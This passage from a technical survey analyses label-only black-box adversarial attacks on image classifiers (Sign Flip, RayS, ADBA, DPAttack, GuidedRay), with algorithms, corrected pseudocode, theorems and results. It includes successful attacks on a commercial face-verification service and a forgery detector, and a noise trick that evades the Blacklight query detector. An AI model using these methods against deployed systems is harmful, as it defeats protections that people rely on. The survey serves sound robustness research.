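Weilun Chen and colleagues start with α = 0.004, about one step on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, and flip each sign with probability 0.001. This flips about three signs in a CIFAR-10 image and 150 in a 224 by 224 colour image.

The number of signs flipped at once has to be small because random flips change correct signs as well as wrong ones. Suppose 45% of the signs differ from those of a good perturbation. Flipping three random signs increases the agreement 43% of the time, but flipping 150 does so only about 9% of the time. When only a quarter of the signs are wrong, flipping three increases the agreement 16% of the time, and flipping 150 almost never does.

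The attack adjusts α and the flip probability every ten rounds. It multiplies α by 1.5 if more than 70% of recent projections succeeded and divides it by 1.5 if fewer than 30% did. The flip probability rises or falls by 0.001 under the same rule, but stays between 0.0001 and 0.01. Each successful flip also makes the flipped entries slightly less likely to flip again and the others slightly more likely.

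On ImageNet, the attacker samples the noise and the flips on a grid half the image's width and height, then enlarges them to full size by interpolation. This reduces the number of entries to search from 150,528 to 37,632, and neighbouring pixels tend to flip together.

### A random search at the edge of ray search

Sign Flip is a random search that neither estimates a gradient nor measures the boundary distance g(θ) exactly. The current distortion m is only an upper bound on the L-infinity distance to the boundary along δ, and projection lowers that bound when possible. Like Boundary Attack, Sign Flip combines random moves with small steps inwards.

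A flip query tests a new direction at the old distance, like a sign query in Sign-OPT, but with distance measured in the L-infinity norm. Sign-OPT combines 200 query results, both favourable and unfavourable, into a gradient estimate, while Sign Flip acts on each favourable result immediately and discards the rest. *RayS* (2020) replaced the random flips with a systematic search over blocks of signs.

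Strictly speaking, δ doesn't have to be a sign vector. Clipping pushes large entries to the limit, but smaller ones can stay below it.

### Results on undefended models

Weilun Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.031 (8/255). On CIFAR-10 they attacked a ResNet-18 on 953 images, with at most 2,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 10,000 for targeted ones. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images and 20,000 queries for untargeted attacks, and 200 images and 100,000 queries for targeted ones. The table lists the success rate for untargeted attacks first and for targeted attacks second.

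| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign Flip | 95.4% / 99.4% | 98.2% / 99.3% | 92.1% / 95.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 87.1% / 86.9% | 96.1% / 84.5% | 19.4% / 0.0% |
| Boundary Attack | 40.2% / 47.5% | 55.5% / 11.4% | 45.3% / 3.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 19.7% / 21.5% | 31.8% / 2.7% | 25.0% / 0.0% |

Sign Flip had the highest success rate in every column, and its lead was largest in targeted attacks. HopSkipJump came close in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, where it averaged 4,370 queries and Sign Flip averaged 2,712. HopSkipJump did far worse on Inception-v3, which is suspicious because it did well on the other three ImageNet networks. The other attacks ran with their default settings, which may not have suited Inception-v3.

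The sign flips account for most of the attack's success. Without them, the CIFAR-10 success rates fell to 9.1% for untargeted attacks and 0.2% for targeted ones. Projection alone did worse than guessing random corners, which fooled the model on 43.0% of images.

Half resolution helped less consistently. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, it cut the average number of queries from 29,440 to 22,538. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, the average rose from 3,759 to 4,501, while the success rate rose by one percentage point.

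In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, a rival evolutionary attack averaged 18,164 queries and succeeded on only 4.3% of images. Sign Flip averaged 36,681 queries, but needed 6,657 on the images where the rival succeeded.

### Defended models and a commercial service

Sign Flip did particularly well against two defences that quantize pixels, reducing each value to one of a few levels. It fooled a CIFAR-10 model protected by thermometer encoding on 92.3% of images within 50,000 queries, while the next best label-only attack reached 34.1%. Against bit-depth reduction on ImageNet, Sign Flip reached 91.2%, the next best attack 75.3%, and HopSkipJump 8.4%. A likely reason is that quantization erases the tiny changes that HopSkipJump uses to probe the boundary, whereas a flipped sign moves a pixel by up to twice the current distortion.

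Two other defences were weaker than white-box tests had suggested. PGD fooled a CIFAR-10 model trained with FeatScatter on 23.2% of images, but Sign Flip fooled it on 52.3%. For kWTA, which changes the network's activation function, the figures were 33.6% and 74.7%. PGD had therefore missed many adversarial examples within the limit.

White-box attacks still outperformed Sign Flip against ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a white-box attack succeeded on 50.9% of images, while Sign Flip succeeded on 41.6%, even with 100,000 queries. The gap was wider against FeatDenoise, an ImageNet defence, where PGD succeeded on 88.0% of images and Sign Flip on 51.3%.

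The researchers also attacked Tencent's face-verification service, which compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. They used only whether the score was above 70. With ε = 0.062 and 5,000 queries, Sign Flip succeeded on nine of ten pairs of photographs, the evolutionary attack on five, HopSkipJump on two and Sign-OPT on none. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the attack works on a deployed service.

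### Later tests on robust models

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that random search generally needs fewer queries than gradient estimation in untargeted L-infinity attacks. However, Sign Flip achieves little against well-defended models when the query budget is small.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested Sign Flip on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and only 1,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 4.3% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and on 1.7% against Swin-L, a large transformer with a stronger defence. Square Attack, which also searches randomly over changes of ±ε but sees the model's scores, reached 16.1% and 8.7%. AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks for testing defences, reached 43.8% and 26.0%.

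The low budget explains part of this. Sign Flip stayed below 40% even on an undefended ResNet-50. In the original experiments, which allowed twice as many queries, its median successful attack on that network took 1,288. The figures of Djilani and colleagues therefore show what Sign Flip can do in 1,000 queries, but they are weak evidence of how robust these models are to an attacker who can make more.

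### Face-forgery detectors

A face-forgery detector labels a picture of a face as real or fake, and the attacker wants a fake to pass as real. Zhaoyu Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection*, found that label-only attacks often fail before the search begins, because they usually start from random noise and detectors label noisy faces as fake. Starting from a real face usually solves this, but it can leave visible traces of that face in the result.

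With real faces as starting points, ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, Sign Flip succeeded on at least 97% of images from the CelebDF dataset against each of the six detectors. The median query count was 12 for five of the detectors, which is what ten steps of binary search and one round of projection and flipping would use. The attack succeeded on these detectors mostly because of the starting image, so the results are stronger evidence of the detectors' weakness than of the search's effectiveness.

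On a second dataset, FaceForensics++, Sign Flip succeeded on more than 93% of images against five detectors but on none against the sixth, EfficientNet-b4. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues developed a successor that keeps the random flips, adds noise to the image's frequencies rather than its pixels, and uses a face-recognition model to improve the starting image. It succeeded on 97.0% of images against EfficientNet-b4, so the flips probably did not cause Sign Flip's failure there. In an ablation on a ResNet-50 detector, the better starting image cut the average number of queries from 58 to 27, while the frequency noise alone cut it only to 54.

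They also tested both attacks on Tencent's commercial forgery detector, using 100 fake faces and at most 1,000 queries each. At ε = 0.062, Sign Flip succeeded on 40% and the successor on 66%. With the limit doubled, the success rates were nearly equal, at 74% and 75%.

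## RayS: a greedy search over sign vectors

Sign Flip changes a few random signs at a time. RayS, short for Ray Searching attack, goes through the signs in a fixed order and measures the boundary distance after every flip that helps. Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu presented it in *RayS* at the KDD conference in 2020. It minimizes the same g(θ) as OPT and Sign-OPT, but only over sign vectors:

min g(θ) over all θ in {−1, +1}^d

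where d is the number of input values. Under an L-infinity limit this restriction costs little, because good perturbations tend to lie at or near the corners of the ball. Chen and Gu took the idea from *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, whose attack also searches the corners but compares them by the model's scores.

The restriction makes the continuous problem discrete. The attacker no longer needs a gradient estimate, a step size or a tilt β, but must choose among 2^d candidates. For a CIFAR-10 image that number has 925 digits, so RayS improves a single candidate step by step instead of comparing them all.

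Sign vectors also remove the conflict between the two norms. They all have an L2 length of √d, so a boundary at L2 distance r along one of them is at L-infinity distance r/√d. The sign vector with the smallest L2 distance therefore also has the smallest L-infinity distance, apart from small differences where a pixel reaches 0 or 1 and can't move further. The attacker doesn't need the smoothed penalty that OPT uses for L-infinity limits. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so the usual L-infinity limit of 0.031 corresponds to an L2 radius of about 1.72. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a limit of 0.05 corresponds to 19.4.

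### Flip, check, search

The attacker tracks the best direction found so far and its distance to the boundary, called the best radius. The direction starts as all ones and the radius starts at infinity. In the first stage, the whole vector is one block. The attacker then doubles the number of blocks at each stage until each block is a single entry.

The attacker goes through the blocks in turn, flipping all the signs in a block and querying the model at the best radius along the new direction. Chen and Gu call this query the fast check. If the image keeps its original label, the attacker undoes the flip. If the label is wrong, the new direction reaches the boundary sooner, so the attacker keeps the flip and finds the new best radius by binary search. The attack ends when the distortion is within ε or the queries run out.

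The first check is a special case because the best radius is still infinite. The first flip turns every sign negative, so the check moves every value down without limit and clips it to the valid range, which gives a black image. If the model gives this image a label other than the original, the binary search starts from √d, the distance at which every value has moved by 1.

The correct binary search is as follows:

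1. Set low to 0 and high to the best radius, or to √d if that is smaller.
2. Query the point halfway between low and high.
3. If it has the original label, move low up to that point. Otherwise, move high down to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap is no more than the tolerance, then return high.

The paper's pseudocode swaps the two branches of step 3. Suppose high is 5 and the boundary is at 0.71. The first midpoint, 2.5, has a wrong label, so the printed version would move low up to 2.5. All later midpoints would also have wrong labels, so the search would return 5 and miss the improvement from the flip. If the boundary were at 4, the first midpoint would have the original label, and the printed version would keep halving high until it returned almost zero, where the model still classifies the image correctly.

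The code released with *RayS* has the branches the right way round, so the experiments presumably weren't affected by the mistake. The code also numbers the blocks from 0. The printed version numbers them from 1 but doesn't adjust the test that ends a stage, so it would never leave the first stage.

### A run with two pixels

Take the boundary 3a − 4b = 5, which is the earlier line with the sign of b reversed. Measured in the L-infinity norm, the four sign vectors have these distances:

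| Direction | 3a − 4b per unit of distance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | never crosses |
| (−1, 1) | −7 | never crosses |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 5 |
| (1, −1) | 7 | 0.71 |

The attacker starts with (1, 1) and flips both signs. The new direction, (−1, −1), crosses the line, and a binary search finds that the distance is 5.

Each pixel is now its own block. Flipping the first gives (1, −1), and the fast check queries the point (5, −5). There 3a − 4b is 35, well past the line, so the check passes and a binary search reduces the best radius to 0.71. Flipping the second pixel gives (1, 1), which fails the check at (0.71, 0.71). In the next pass, flipping the first pixel gives (−1, −1) again, which fails because the attacker now tests it at 0.71 instead of 5, so no single flip helps. The attacker ran two binary searches and never had to try (−1, 1).

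### What one failed check saves

The released code runs its binary search to a tolerance of 0.001 in L2 distance, which takes 11 queries at a best radius of 1.72. A failed check takes one query and lets the attacker skip that search. Measuring the boundary along a rejected direction would take even more queries, because it normally lies beyond the best radius. The attacker would have to search out to a distance of 55.4, which takes 16 queries.

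Suppose one flip in ten helps and each binary search takes 11 queries. Trying ten flips then takes 21 queries: ten checks and one binary search. Running a binary search for every flip would take 110.

The tolerance is stricter than it needs to be. On CIFAR-10 it amounts to a change of 0.000018 per input value, while one step on the usual 0–255 pixel scale is 0.0039, over 200 times as large. Chen and Gu describe RayS as having no settings to tune apart from the query limit. The tolerance is technically also a setting, but the attacker can keep the same value across models.

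The fast check is the same query as the sign query in Sign-OPT, as Chen and Gu acknowledge, but RayS uses the answer differently. Sign-OPT treats each answer as the sign of a slope in a gradient estimate, so each tilt must be tiny. In RayS, the attacker uses the answer to accept or reject the new direction, so the change can be any size. Flipping half the signs turns the ray by 90 degrees, flipping a quarter turns it by 60, and flipping one in 256 still turns it by about 7.

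The drawback is that the attacker learns almost nothing from a failed check. It rules out one flip from the current direction but isn't used in any later step, whereas in Sign-OPT a +1 is as useful as a −1.

Like a +1 in Sign-OPT, a failed check can be wrong if the ray crosses a thin misclassified region before the tested point. Chen and Gu's statement that the distance along a rejected direction "can only be worse" assumes that the ray crosses no such region.

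### Why whole blocks of signs

Checking the signs one at a time would take 150,528 queries per pass over a 224 by 224 colour image. Flipping whole blocks is much faster, as long as the values in a block need the same sign.

A ray along the sign vector θ crosses a flat boundary at an L-infinity distance of c/Σwᵢθᵢ, so the attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. If a block of four values has all its signs set to −1 and the weights wᵢ are 3, 2, 4 and 1, flipping the block raises the sum by 20. If the weights are 3, −2, 4 and −4, flipping the block raises the sum by only 2, although flipping just the two wrong signs would raise it by 14. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* calls this effect gain cancellation.

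Block search therefore depends on neighbouring pixels having gradients of the same sign. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested a closely related property on 5,000 ImageNet images. They divided each gradient into square tiles, replaced the values in each tile with their average, and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient. The similarity stayed fairly high even for large tiles.

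They also found that an attack can succeed even with many of the signs wrong. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random, so about 60% were right overall. A single step of 0.05 in that direction still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. A coarse pattern of blocks may well get about 60% of the signs right.

RayS often succeeds while its blocks are still coarse. On ResNet-50, the median successful attack took 296 queries. Measuring the first direction takes about 20 queries and each later direction takes at least one, so this attack can't have gone beyond the stage with 256 blocks of 588 values each.

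The evidence from square tiles doesn't quite fit these blocks, because they aren't square. The released code flattens the image into one long list and cuts it into equal runs. In PyTorch, the software library it uses, the list holds all the red values row by row, then the green, then the blue. When the list is cut in two, the first half therefore contains all the red values and the top half of the green ones. A block of 588 values covers just over two and a half rows in one colour, so it joins pixels at opposite edges of the picture. A square of similar area would be about 24 pixels wide. The attack in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* uses squares and splits each into four smaller ones.

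*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* also reports evidence against the assumption for the pixels that matter most. Among the 2% of gradient entries with the largest magnitudes, runs of equal signs average about one pixel in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers. RayS can set such signs individually only in its last stages, which it rarely reaches on large images. It still works because it needs only partial agreement, but a better way to group the pixels could improve it.

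### What the local-optimum theorem guarantees

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the version of RayS that flips one sign at a time ends at a local optimum, meaning a sign vector whose boundary distance no single flip can reduce. Their proof is that if a single flip could reduce the distance, the next pass through the signs would find it. The same argument applies to the block version because it eventually flips single signs too.

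If the boundary is flat and the ray crosses it, a locally optimal sign vector is also globally optimal. Each sign adds its own term to the dot product of the sign vector with the boundary's normal vector, so the attacker can correct each wrong sign separately. On other boundaries, flipping two signs together may help even when flipping either one alone does not.

For example, suppose the label is wrong wherever a + b ≤ −2 or a + b ≥ 1. RayS first flips both signs and finds (−1, −1), at a distance of 1. Flipping either pixel from there gives a ray on which a + b is always 0, so the ray never reaches a wrong label. RayS stops at a distance of 1, although flipping both pixels would give (1, 1), at a distance of 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem covers the 3,072 single flips from the final vector but none of the 4.7 million possible pairs of flips.

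*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* proves a similar result for its score-based search and also bounds how far a local optimum can fall short of the best solution. The bound is useful if the benefit of raising one more pixel roughly shrinks as the attacker raises others. Chen and Gu give no such bound for RayS.

The theorem's requirement of "enough queries" is also demanding. On CIFAR-10, the released code tries about 3,600 block flips before it reaches single signs, and a full pass through those takes another 3,072 checks. To confirm a local optimum, the attacker needs a complete pass in which no flip gives an improvement. A budget of 10,000 queries might just allow this. On a 224 by 224 colour image, about 187,000 block flips come before the single signs. An attacker with 10,000 queries never gets to blocks of fewer than 19 values, so the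 theorem doesn't apply to such a run.

### Results on undefended models

Chen and Gu attacked four undefended networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images for each and at most 10,000 queries per image. An attack stopped as soon as its perturbation was within the L-infinity limit, which was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for the two ImageNet networks. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had seven layers and were as accurate as those in the OPT experiments. All the attacks were untargeted, and targeted versions of RayS came later.

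The table shows the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 100.0% (107) | 99.8% (793) | 99.8% (574) | 98.9% (748) |
| HopSkipJump | 91.2% (162) | 99.7% (1,022) | 19.9% (750) | 23.7% (652) |
| Sign-OPT | 62.8% (3,784) | 60.1% (2,601) | 36.0% (3,104) | 39.9% (2,625) |
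| OPT | 20.9% (3,261) | 31.0% (2,253) | 14.2% (1,345) | 21.9% (2,376) |

PGD, with full access to the model, fooled all four networks on every image, so RayS came very close to a white-box attack.

CIFAR-10 gives the fairest comparison of query counts, because RayS and HopSkipJump fooled almost the same number of images. RayS needed 22% fewer queries on average, and its median was 344, compared with 714 for HopSkipJump.

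On the ImageNet networks, the query counts make the other attacks look much better than they were, because the counts cover only the images each attack fooled. On ResNet-50, the median was 183 queries for HopSkipJump and 296 for RayS. But HopSkipJump fooled only 199 images, about 100 of them within 183 queries, while RayS fooled about 500 within 296. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump's average rises to about 8,160 and RayS's to only 593.

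The same problem affects the two older attacks. On ResNet-50, OPT averages less than half as many queries as Sign-OPT, but only because its average covers the 142 images that were easiest for it, while Sign-OPT fooled 360. If failures count as 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT averages about 7,520 and OPT about 8,770. Chen and Gu point out this problem when discussing the MNIST results.

OPT and Sign-OPT were also at a disadvantage because they were designed mainly to minimize L2 distortion. If a perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour image has random Gaussian entries, the largest of its 150,528 entries is about 4.6 times the typical size, so its L2 length can't exceed about 4.2 under an L-infinity limit of 0.05. A sign vector can reach the maximum L2 length under that limit, which is 19.4. An L2 attack can therefore find a perturbation with a far smaller L2 length than RayS's and still exceed the L-infinity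 limit. Chen and Gu note that their results don't contradict Sign-OPT's good results under the L2 norm.

This explains less about HopSkipJump, because Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) designed a version of it for L-infinity distortion in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. Its 19.9% success rate on ResNet-50 is also hard to reconcile with the Sign Flip experiments, in which HopSkipJump fooled the same kind of network on 96.1% of images at a stricter limit of 0.031. Those experiments allowed 20,000 queries, but successful attacks averaged 4,370, so HopSkipJump must have fooled more than half of the images within 10,000. The difference probably comes from the implementation or its settings, so RayS's lead over HopSkipJump on ImageNet may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

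A later comparison on ResNet-50 in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* doesn't settle this. HopSkipJump again did badly, with a success rate of 20.5% at a limit of 500 queries and 21.0% at 5,000. So small a gain is odd, because the attack should keep shrinking its perturbation as it gets more queries.

The results for RayS itself held up well. At the same perturbation limit of 0.05, it fooled ResNet-50 on 89.5% of 200 images within 1,000 queries and on all of them within 5,000, with a median of 263 queries. It was much weaker with very few queries, succeeding on 16.5% of images within 50 and 25% within 100. One reason is that its first ray crossed the boundary at an average L-infinity distance of 0.518, compared with 0.363 for rays in the direction of random Gaussian noise.

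## After RayS: cheaper comparisons and targeted attacks

RayS runs a binary search after every flip that helps, starts from the all-ones vector for every image, and handles only untargeted attacks. Later attacks each address one of these weaknesses. ADBA (2024) compares directions without measuring their distances, DPAttack (January 2026) chooses a better starting vector, and GuidedRay (September 2026) searches for a direction that reaches a chosen class. All three search over sign vectors. Distances below are L-infinity unless stated otherwise.

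### Comparing two directions at one radius

In each round of ADBA, the attacker flips two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate directions. The attacker can find which is closer to the boundary without measuring either distance, by testing both at any radius between the two distances, where only the better candidate is misclassified.

The attacker first queries both candidates at the current best radius. If neither is misclassified, the attacker keeps the old direction and the round ends. If only one is misclassified, the attacker keeps that candidate. If both are, the radius is too large to separate them, so the attacker searches smaller radii, lowering the radius when both are misclassified and raising it when neither is. The search stops when exactly one candidate is misclassified, or when the remaining range is below 0.002, in which case the attacker takes the first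 candidate.

Suppose the best radius so far is 0.064 and two candidate directions reach the boundary at 0.040 and 0.050. The attacker tests both at 0.064, where both cross, then at 0.032, where neither does, and then at 0.048, where only the first does. The attacker therefore learns in six queries that the first direction is shorter. Two full binary searches from 0.064 would take 12 queries at a tolerance of 0.001, or 30 at the finer tolerance in RayS's released code for a 224 by 224 colour image.

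The attacker records 0.048 as the new best radius, although the true distance is 0.040. A later candidate at 0.045 could therefore replace this direction, even though this direction is better. The researchers tested a version that also compares each winner with the old direction, which raised the average number of queries by 7% to 18%.

The count of two full searches overstates ADBA's savings, since RayS also rejects an unhelpful flip with one query. ADBA saves queries only when a flip helps. Its drawback is that when both flips help, it keeps only the better one, whereas RayS can keep both, one after the other.

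The pseudocode in *ADBA* updates the search range in the wrong order, although the paper's text describes the correct order. In the example, following the pseudocode would stop the search at a radius of 0.030, where both candidates still have the original label.

### Choosing the radius

If each candidate crosses at the test radius with probability a, independently of the other, exactly one crosses with probability 2a(1 − a). This is largest when a is one half, so the best test radius is the median of the distances. Half of the tests at that radius separate the candidates, so a comparison takes two tests on average, or four queries, not counting the two queries at the current best radius.

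The researchers measured the distances on 100 ImageNet pictures and found that they cluster near the current best radius, because most helpful flips reduce the distance only slightly. The median of their fitted curve is about 73% of the best radius. In the example, the second test would therefore be at 0.047 instead of 0.032, and the attacker would need four queries instead of six. This version is called ADBA-md.

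One argument for the curve is mistaken. The researchers conclude that the two candidates' distances follow the same distribution because a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value below 0.000001, but such a small value is evidence that the distributions differ. Still, the attack doesn't seem to need an accurate curve. With the same settings, it also cut the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 from 813 for RayS to 482.

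ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.3% of images against six undefended ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. It used 35% to 58% fewer queries on average than RayS. On ResNet-50, RayS averaged 1,244 queries, ADBA with simple halving averaged 769, and ADBA-md averaged 686.

ADBA also starts from all ones, so these gains come almost entirely from the search. The experiments don't show how much RayS would gain from stopping its binary searches earlier. On adversarially trained models, ADBA still uses fewer queries than RayS but succeeds on about as many images. In a later test with at most 1,000 queries, ADBA's successful attacks averaged 143 queries on ImageNet and 211 on CIFAR-10, compared with 189 and 290 for RayS. ADBA succeeded on 45.0% of the ImageNet images and 20.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, and RayS on 44.5% and 20.5%.

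### A better starting vector

The later test comes from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which introduced DPAttack. Its starting vector takes no queries to build:

1. Split the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each into small square blocks.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
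3. Measure how much the strength of each pattern varies between blocks, and add random noise to that pattern in proportion.
4. Convert the result back to pixels and keep only the sign of each change.

Natural images vary mostly in their coarse patterns, so the vector consists of patches whose values share a sign, instead of fine noise. On ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary along this vector was 0.078, less than a sixth of the distance along RayS's first ray.

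The attacker then uses some queries to improve the starting vector. They build one vector for each of several block sizes, test them all at a common radius and drop those that fail, much as in ADBA. This takes about 15 queries on an ordinary model. They also compare the best of these with a vector made from random coloured squares and keep the closer one.

The researchers' explanation is that models are most sensitive to noise in the patterns that vary most in clean images. For a Vision Transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was above 0.8 in every channel. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness, the channel where models are most sensitive. The starting direction still worked well on ResNet-50, but so did simpler ones. Random coloured squares gave an average distance of 0.091, and a vector of alternating equal stretches of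 +1 and −1 gave 0.108. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using coarse patches of any kind.

### Flipping whole runs

RayS's equal blocks would cut through these patches. Suppose the starting vector is

(+1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1)

RayS would cut this vector after the fourth entry, splitting the pair of −1s. DPAttack instead treats each run of equal signs as one unit, so the vector has four units. The attacker sorts the runs by sign, merges them into large groups and compares flips of neighbouring groups in pairs, as in ADBA. Each later stage uses smaller groups. If only one candidate in a pair crosses the decision boundary, the attacker can also compare it with a promising direction saved from an earlier pair.

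With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, an ImageNet picture has about 11,000 runs instead of 150,528 separate values. The attack normally doesn't split a run, so if pixels in the same run need different signs, some of them keep the wrong sign.

### What the theorems prove

The paper's five theorems concern how well a sign vector matches the signs of the loss gradient. They support the attack less strongly than the paper's experiments do.

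Theorem 1 considers m random sign vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of them has a cosine of at least ζ with the gradient if

m ≥ ln(1/δ) · exp(C·d·ζ²)

for some constant C of at least 1. On CIFAR-10, an even chance of a cosine of 0.1 would take about 15 trillion vectors with C = 1. (The paper prints 1.5 to the power of 13, presumably a slip for 1.5 × 10¹³.) This shows that guessing is hopeless, but RayS doesn't draw its vectors at random, so the theorem doesn't describe its progress.

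Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on how well RayS's final vector matches the gradient's signs. It assumes that RayS picks nearly the most influential block at each stage, where influence is the sum of the gradient's absolute values in the block. The proof also assumes that flipping a more influential block changes the loss more, which isn't always true. If all the signs in a block are equal, the effect of flipping it depends on the sum of its gradient values. A block with values 3, −2, 4 and −4 has an influence of 13, but its values add up to 1. A block with four values of 1 has an influence of 4, yet flipping it changes the loss four times as much.

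DPAttack's starting vector matches half of the gradient's signs on average, like any random start, because the attacker draws the noise without knowing the gradient and every noise pattern is as likely as its exact opposite. The expected match exceeds half in Theorem 3 because of an assumption that the noise is correlated with a stand-in for the gradient. The short starting distances need another explanation, perhaps that coarse patches disrupt the image whatever their signs.

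According to Theorem 4, flipping runs gives at least as good an expected match as flipping RayS's blocks after any number of queries. The theorem assumes that the gradient's signs form patches and that the start is slightly better than chance within them. The proof also assumes that the gains from neighbouring runs always oppose each other. But when both runs are wrong, flipping them together gains more than flipping either one, so the proof doesn't cover every case.

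Theorem 5 compares how many tests each search needs to find a patch of equal gradient signs. For a patch of size |B|, RayS needs on the order of log₂(d/|B|) tests, while DPAttack needs about as many as there are starting runs touching the patch. For a single-pixel patch in an ImageNet picture, that is about 17 tests for RayS and one for DPAttack. DPAttack needs only one because a single pixel lies in exactly one run, but flipping that run also flips its other pixels, so the test doesn't ensure that the pixel ends up with the right sign.

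### Where DPAttack's gains come from

The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks with ε = 0.05 on 200 images per model. The CLIP model classified images from ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual settings. DPAttack chose its block size separately for each image.

| Target | Queries | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
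| ResNet-50 | 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| CLIP | 50 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| CLIP | 500 | 38.0% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| CLIP | 3,000 | 73.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

DPAttack's lead is largest with few queries, when the starting direction matters most. A version with a fixed block size fooled ResNet-50 on 37% of images within ten queries, too few for a search to improve that direction much.

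An ablation with 500 queries combined different starts with two ways of grouping the flips. The WideResNet-50 had adversarial training.

| Target | Groups | All ones | Gaussian noise | DPAttack's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | equal blocks | 75.5% | 52.5% | 77.0% |
| Vision Transformer | runs | 75.5% | 70.5% | 85.5% |
| WideResNet-50 | equal blocks | 45.0% | 16.5% | 37.0% |
| WideResNet-50 | runs | 45.0% | 42.0% | 50.5% |

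The gain comes from combining the better start with grouping by runs. At this budget, the better start alone adds almost nothing, and on the WideResNet-50 it makes the attack worse. Grouping by runs doesn't help an all-ones start, since that vector is a single run.

How much the start and the search each contribute depends on the query budget. On the Vision Transformer, replacing the runs with equal blocks made no difference at 100 queries, but lost 11 percentage points at 300 and half a point at 10,000. The start therefore accounts for nearly all of the early gain, and the search for most of the gain at a few hundred queries.

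The researchers also tested Blacklight, a defence that detects series of very similar queries. It detected DPAttack about 77% of the time. After they added random noise to each tested direction, Blacklight never detected the attack, which still fooled a Vision Transformer on 43% of images within 100 queries. Blacklight detected the rival attacks at least 95% of the time, but the researchers didn't add noise to those, so the comparison doesn't show that DPAttack's search is harder to detect.

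### Why targeted attacks need another start

DPAttack is also untargeted. In a targeted attack, g(θ) is infinite for every ray that misses the target class, and most rays miss it. *GuidedRay* tested this by taking sign vectors that pointed roughly towards images of other classes and checking 200 points along each ray. The rays reached a randomly chosen target class 21.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on ImageNet. Multiplying these rates by the number of wrong classes suggests that an average ray passes through about two of the 9 wrong classes on CIFAR-10, four of the 99 on CIFAR-100 and five of the 999 on ImageNet.

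RayS does even worse because the first directions it tries are nearly identical. On both CIFAR datasets, the first 1,000 had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.994. On ImageNet, RayS didn't find a ray to the target class for any image within 10,000 queries.

An image of the target class helps, but the attacker can't simply aim a sign vector at it. If the original is (0.5, 0.5) and the target image is (0.9, 0.6), the direction between them is (0.4, 0.1), and keeping only its signs gives (1, 1). At the same L2 distance as the target image, the ray along (1, 1) reaches (0.79, 0.79), which may belong to another class. In the same test, rays based on target images reached the target class 38.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet.

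### Finding a ray, then shortening it

In GuidedRay, the attacker tries many versions of the target image, randomly altered by adding noise, rotating, cropping and enlarging, or changing colours. For each version, they take the signs of its difference from the original image and query one point on the resulting ray, at the same L2 distance from the original as the altered image. If that point has the target label, g is finite and the attacker has a starting direction. Otherwise, they discard the candidate, even though its ray might reach the target at another distance.

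Variety matters because similar candidates tend to fail together. In a CIFAR-10 test with sets of 200 candidates based on target images, individual candidates worked about 38% of the time in the least varied sets and 40% in the most varied, but the share of sets with at least one working candidate rose from 73% to 98%.

Once a candidate passes, the attacker uses binary search to measure its distance to the decision boundary, then starts RayS's block search from it. The attacker now checks each query for the target label instead of any wrong label. If no candidate passes, the attack falls back on the all-ones vector, although in the targeted experiments it could keep searching until it ran out of queries.

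Finding the first ray can take many queries. With one target image and at most 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a ray for 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 42.0% of ImageNet images. The reported averages imply that its successful searches took about 390 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,100 on ImageNet.

The paper also reports that 47.2% of unaltered ImageNet target images pass the one-query test. This conflicts with the 10.1% success rate above, which came from checking 200 points on the same kind of ray. Part of the difference may be because the 200-point check kept every pixel within its valid range, whereas the formula for the one-query test doesn't.

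### GuidedRay's results

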